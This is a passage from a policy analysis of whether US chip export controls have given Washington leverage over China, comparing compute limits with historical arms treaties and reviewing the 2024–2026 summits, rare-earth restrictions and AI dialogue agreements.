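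The Washington ratio is a discouraging precedent for a deal on compute. Japan accepted 60% of America's tonnage when, by its own count, it already had about 70%, and it also received a secure home region. China has roughly a seventh of America's compute, so Beijing would have to accept 14% if a deal froze the current ratio. To offer China the 60% that Japan got, the United States would have to let that ratio rise more than fourfold, which supporters of denial would probably regard as surrender.

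### How compute differs from weapons

Unlike missiles, chips can be sold to a rival, so the United States can reward a concession without disarming. The threat to withhold chips is also much more credible than a nuclear threat, because Washington is already carrying it out with only modest harm to itself. Sechser and Fuhrmann's main reason for expecting nuclear coercion to fail therefore applies poorly to chips, and the nuclear statistics may understate the leverage that export controls provide. But a rival under a chip embargo can buy from someone else or rent computing power, while a country without a bomb had no such options.

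A limit costs more when the technology also has civilian uses. All three governments at Washington saved money by scrapping ships that had no other purpose. Capping compute would also slow drug research, office software and other work that runs on the same chips, so both countries would give up income as well as military power. Atomic energy raised a milder version of this problem. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, note that many early plans for controlling it started from its having both civilian and military uses. The United States proposed putting the dangerous stages under an international authority. Nobody has proposed terms that both governments would be likely to accept for doing the same with data centres.

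It is also hard to tell when a lead in AI has ended. The world knew that the American nuclear monopoly was over once the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Chinese models can draw closer to American ones month by month without any comparable event, and the two governments can disagree about the size of the gap even when they look at the same test scores.

Deciding what a treaty should count is hard. In 1972, US and Soviet negotiators limited missile launchers but not the warheads on them, and the number of warheads multiplied. A limit on chips could fail in the same way, because better methods keep increasing what each chip can do. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every eight months, as CNAS reports, then two years into a complete freeze each country could train models that would have needed eight times as much compute when the freeze began.

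## What the US–China talks of 2025 and 2026 show

American and Chinese leaders met four times between October 2025 and November 2026, with the chip controls in force throughout. Their talks are the most direct evidence on whether the controls win concessions from China.

Chips gave Washington leverage if Beijing made a concession after a credible American offer or threat about chips, and if no other explanation fits the concession equally well. China's participation in talks while the controls were in force is not enough to show this. A Chinese promise to lift a restriction it had imposed a few weeks earlier also counts for little, because it only returns the United States to where it started. The same test applies to whether China's restrictions on minerals gave Beijing leverage.

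| Date | American step | Chinese step | What each side wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Restricts high-bandwidth memory | Bans sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US | Neither stated a specific demand | Memory controls stay; China suspends its ban in November 2025 |
| April to July 2025 | Raises tariffs, stops H20 sales, restricts chip-design software | Requires licences for seven rare earths | US: magnets. China: lower tariffs, looser controls | Both cut tariffs; magnet exports recover; the US reverses course on the H20 and software |
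| September to November 2025 | Extends its blacklist to affiliates | Announces much broader rare-earth controls | Each wants the other's new rule gone | Both suspend their new rules for a year |
| December 2025 | Offers the H200 | Holds up purchases | US: a quarter of the revenue | No Chinese concession |
| May 2026, Beijing | Does not discuss chip controls | Announces an AI dialogue | Both: a stable truce | New boards for trade and investment |
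| September 2026, Washington | Takes security controls off the table | Does not raise them | Both: a longer truce | Truce to 10 January 2027; AI dialogue and incident channel |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | Restricts remote access | Threatens countermeasures, then extends its pause on the minerals ban | China: a return to consultation | The rule takes effect; the leaders promise AI guardrails |

### Trading new restrictions in 2025

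China had retaliated against a chip rule before President Trump returned to office. In December 2024, a day after Washington restricted high-bandwidth memory, Beijing banned sales of several minerals to the United States. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that the ban was widely seen as retaliation for the chip controls. Trump had not yet imposed his tariffs, so the ban is better evidence of retaliation against chip controls than Beijing's threat over remote access two years later. But China suspended the ban while the memory controls were still in force, so it did not work as leverage.

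In April 2025, after Trump's tariffs, China began requiring export licenses for seven rare-earth metals and magnets made from them. Manufacturers in several countries soon ran short. Over the next three months, both governments cut tariffs, China approved more magnet exports, and the United States withdrew its new restrictions on chip-design software. *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, credits the Chinese controls with helping to make Washington back down.

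China has a better claim than the United States to have used leverage in July 2025, when Washington reversed its restriction on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China. The reversal is still the most promising example of American leverage, because Lutnick linked it to China's magnet exports, though Bessent did not. But China had exported magnets without requiring special licences until 4 April, five days before Washington told Nvidia to stop selling the H20. If Lutnick was right, the United States gave up a new restriction to regain a supply it had had until that April. Nvidia was also lobbying to resume sales, which may have contributed to the reversal.

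The next exchange was more even. At the end of September 2025, the Commerce Department extended its blacklist to any company at least half-owned by companies already on it. Ten days after this "affiliates rule", China announced controls on foreign-made products containing even small amounts of its rare earths. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff, then met Xi in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October.

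The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists the terms. The United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year, cut its tariffs by 10 percentage points and kept higher ones on hold. China suspended its October controls, agreed to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans a year until 2028, and promised to end its investigations of American chip companies.

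Busan comes closest to passing the test, because Washington suspended a technology control and Beijing made concessions at the same time. However, the suspension of the affiliates rule was one of several things on offer, and the tariff threat may have mattered more. In the main exchange, each government also got the other to withdraw only a restriction that was less than two months old. Neither got the other to remove an older one, and the American chip controls of 2022 to 2024 and China's licensing rules of April 2025 stayed in force.

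The White House also overstated what it had won. It said that China would issue general licences amounting to "the de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023". A year later, Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA that the general licensing requirements remained, along with a ban on sales to the American military. AsiaOne's *US urges China to meet rare earths, agriculture commitments* (2026) reports that on 6 November 2026 Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, were still telling Vice Premier He Lifeng that China must carry out its promises on rare earths immediately. If Beijing can slow deliveries without openly breaking the deal, it keeps much of the leverage that Washington thought the deal had removed.

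### How fast each side can hurt the other

Rare earths are 17 metals used, among other things, to make powerful magnets for electric motors, missiles and many ordinary car parts. The metals are fairly common in the ground but hard to separate from one another. China does roughly nine-tenths of the world's rare-earth refining and makes a similar share of the strongest magnets. It could also withhold other minerals. The Straits Times cites US Geological Survey estimates that in 2025 China produced 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about 80% of its natural graphite and 36% of its mined antimony.

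A single missing part, such as a magnet, can stop a production line. Ford closed its Chicago car plant for a week in May 2025 because of a magnet shortage, less than two months after China began requiring the export licences. A chip embargo works more slowly. Even if Washington also ended China's access to rented computing power, the first visible effect would probably be a delayed AI model.

| | China withholds rare earths and magnets | The United States withholds chips and tools |
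|---|---|---|
| First serious damage | Weeks to months, depending on stocks | Months for rented compute, longer for chips |
| What happens | Factories stop | AI development and services grow more slowly |
| Time to find a substitute | Several years for magnets, longer for some heavy rare earths | Around 2028 for enough memory to ease the shortage, after 2030 for EUV machines |

Japan's experience suggests that replacing Chinese rare earths is slow even for a rich country that tries hard. China interrupted shipments to Japan in 2010 during a dispute over islands. Japan then paid for mining abroad, built up stocks and found ways to use less. More than a decade later, it still bought about 60% of its rare earths from China, down from about 90%. The Pentagon invested in the American producer MP Materials in July 2025, and the company planned to open a large magnet plant in 2028. The hardest metals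 to replace are heavy rare earths such as dysprosium, which keep magnets working at high temperatures.

China's advantage is therefore greatest in a short dispute. If both countries cut off supplies, a lack of magnets might close American car plants before a lack of chips delayed any Chinese AI model. Over five years the chip controls could do more damage, because the United States should be able to build magnet plants sooner than China can build EUV machines. But the truce runs for only a year or a few months at a time, so negotiators keep bargaining under the threat of a short dispute.

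China also earns very little from rare earths compared with the damage a shortage can do, whereas Nvidia could lose billions of dollars a year from a chip ban. But each time China threatens to withhold rare earths, it gives foreign buyers another reason to pay for alternatives, as chip controls do for buyers in China. Triolo argues in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that both governments have overused supply chains as weapons, causing damage "without creating stable leverage". The 2025 record mostly supports him, though China did gain from the threat for a while.

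### Three summits without a bargain over chips

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Greer said afterwards that the two sides had not discussed chip export controls, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. The omission was surprising because Jensen Huang had joined the trip at the last minute and the two governments were at an impasse over the H200. China announced an AI dialogue, but Washington did not immediately issue a similar statement.

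China's main aim may have been to prevent new restrictions. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) argues that Xi wanted to extend the truce and forestall further tariffs and export controls. Triolo describes the Busan deal as a pledge that neither country would take steps the other saw as a major escalation, and he found no sign that the Beijing summit had renewed it. The White House's list of the Busan terms contains no promise to stop adding chip controls. If such a pledge existed, it was vague enough for the two governments to disagree later about whether Washington had broken it.

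Before Xi's visit to Washington in September, Bessent and He Lifeng discussed AI safety in New York. Greer, who was there, said China did not bring up export controls and the United States had excluded all controls that were "national security issues" from that week's trade talks. The Korea Times reports that China's foreign ministry listed eight results of the summit without mentioning the controls.

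The summit produced a US–China dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits, according to the White House statement quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Neither limits the models or data centres either country may build. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

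The two countries dealt with the economy separately. ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reports that Bessent wanted more time to see whether a "bigger deal" was possible. He said China was meeting its soybean target but falling short on other farm goods. The two countries will find it much harder to agree on how to inspect a data centre than on farm purchases, which they still dispute.

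The November meeting in Shenzhen is the best natural test of whether pressure over chips works. The Commerce Department announced the rule on remote access three days before the leaders met, and it took effect on the day of the meeting. The Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* reports that Bessent had pushed for such action for months, while Trump's wish for good relations with Xi slowed it. American officials said the controls were not up for negotiation, which showed resolve but offered Beijing no way to get the rule withdrawn.

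China gave no clear concession in return. Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions using AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese wording in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) is more general. Xi called for the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control". China had accepted a narrower version of the principle two years earlier, when Xi and President Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons.

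Trump then announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what they would cover or when negotiations would take place. The announcement was a change for Trump, who had opposed regulating AI. It may lead to something important, but the two countries have not yet agreed on any rules.

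The September plan had already called for another exchange on AI by November, so the new chip rule cannot explain why AI was on the agenda. The rule might have made Beijing more willing to promise guardrails, but nobody has produced evidence that it did.

### China's response after Shenzhen

China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures. Beijing could have retaliated without announcing anything new by letting the suspension of its ban on mineral exports to the United States expire as scheduled on 27 November. Instead, on 24 November it extended the suspension until 27 January 2027.

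The Straits Times quotes several explanations. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, said that China was being patient while Washington decided how to proceed, and still had many options. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said Beijing was keeping the truce separate from the chip dispute but had kept a "re-escalation switch". Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, thought China had probably planned the extension and announced it a few days early to send Trump a message after he supported Huang's return to Nvidia.

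On 30 November China announced that it will control exports of some legged robots from 29 December. The controls cover robots that meet thresholds for features such as speed, weight or operating temperature. AP's *What to know as China tightens export controls on advanced robots* reports that most two-legged humanoid robots are exempt. Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026) gives the official reason as national security, because armies can use the robots for reconnaissance and bomb disposal, and says China notified some other governments in advance.

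China's export controls on certain robots are weak evidence of retaliation for the chip rule. One analyst told AP that the controls could be a response to the general tightening of access to technology, but Kyle Chan saw them as part of a wider effort by Beijing to control technologies in which China leads. The controls apply to exports to every country and may hurt Chinese companies first. Unitree, a large Chinese robot maker, earns more than 40% of its revenue abroad, and its shares fell 8%, according to The Business Times' *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026). If Beijing had wanted to punish Washington for the chip rule, it could have reimposed the minerals ban, which would have hurt China less.

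The truce has not stopped either country from adding restrictions. Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'* (2026) reports a 1 December statement in which China's commerce ministry complained of more than 20 measures by the American communications regulator since Busan, as well as the remote-access rule and sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups. The United States had just warned companies about new Chinese laws, and on 25 November it announced plans for a 20% tariff on China over excess manufacturing capacity. People familiar with the plan told Bloomberg that total tariffs would not exceed the levels the two countries had agreed. Both governments still seem to be trying not to end the truce.

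### Why China came to the AI talks

Supporters of the controls can point to one change in China's position. Former Biden officials told the South China Morning Post that at the Geneva talks in May 2024, Chinese officials linked progress on AI safety to relief from the controls. In September 2026, China agreed to an AI dialogue without that relief. This change is consistent with Bessent's claim that China was interested because the United States was ahead. If he is right, the controls made China less demanding.

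The timing makes it harder to accept that chip controls brought China into a dialogue. China was still asking for relief at Geneva, well after the controls began, and Washington has both tightened and loosened them since. Washington did not threaten new controls if China refused to join a dialogue, or offer to lift any if it did join. American officials refused to negotiate over the main security controls, so they could not have been bargaining with them in the ordinary sense. The American lead might still have influenced China, but the talks do not show that chip controls led it to take part.

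Chan offers nearly the opposite explanation. He thinks China has stopped pressing for relief because it is more confident in its own chip industry. China's continued reluctance to buy H200s fits this, and Bessent said in November that there had been few orders. But Bessent also thought Chinese chipmakers were many years behind, and the production estimates support him. China may be confident about its future supply without having enough chips now.

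China also has not entirely stopped asking for relief from chip controls. It was reportedly still seeking looser controls on memory before the September summit, and its ministries objected strongly to the November rule. Triolo suggests that both governments avoid discussing chips publicly because domestic opponents would attack any concession. Beijing's silence in one set of talks is therefore weak evidence that it no longer wants relief. It may have learned that asking would block talks it wanted for other reasons.

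One such reason is fear of what AI can do. In the DigiChina forum, Lizzi Lee attributes part of the momentum before the May summit to Mythos, an Anthropic model. The company limited its release because it could find weaknesses in computer systems. Chinese officials first treated the model as hype or an excuse to restrict China's access. They later worried that American companies might have powerful hacking tools while Chinese telephone networks and infrastructure remained exposed. By November Trump was also facing technology outages at home, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director.

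Shared worry about cyberattacks and accidents explains the content of the agreements better than chip controls do. Two governments with that worry would want a way to contact each other and exchange information on risks, and they agreed to both in September. It also explains why they could agree without settling the chip dispute, since an incident channel helps both countries whichever is ahead.

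Mythos gives supporters of denial a more modest argument. China was worried partly because an American company had built a model that Chinese developers could not match or inspect. A lead may therefore push a rival to negotiate by making the danger visible, even if nobody trades access to chips for concessions. But a dangerous Chinese model might have pushed Washington to negotiate in the same way, and the resulting agreement would not necessarily favour the country ahead. To show that the lead improved the terms, supporters would need to point to something China accepted that an equally worried rival with equal technology would have refused, and the published agreements contain no such concession.

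Personal diplomacy explains the tone of the talks and some of the timing. Xi broke with precedent to meet Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, and the two praised each other at length. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis quoted by NDTV, said that "Trump is Xi's best option" for stopping further controls, because others in the administration are more hostile. Xi also faces a leadership congress in 2027 and has reason to avoid a crisis before it. His relationship with Trump did not stop the remote-access rule, but it seems to have delayed it by some months, and China gave up nothing obvious in return.

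Fear of AI incidents best explains what the AI agreements contain, and the damage each country could do to the other best explains why the truce has lasted. Trump and Xi's relationship probably made both the agreements and the truce easier to maintain. The role of chip denial is harder to identify because Washington has rarely tied its chip restrictions to a demand and has refused to trade most of them away.

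The fourth Trump–Xi meeting of the year, at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, could provide clearer evidence. Washington could offer licences for rented compute in return for a limit on Chinese AI that inspectors could check. If China accepted, the controls would have given Washington leverage. Another extension of the truce would show much less, since both countries want one anyway. The current truce ends on 10 January, eight days before the Commerce Department stops taking comments on the remote-access rule, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). If Beijing then lets its pause on the minerals ban lapse on 27 January and cites the chip rule as the reason, it will look as though Beijing was only delaying its response in November. American manufacturers would probably feel the effects before Chinese AI developers did.
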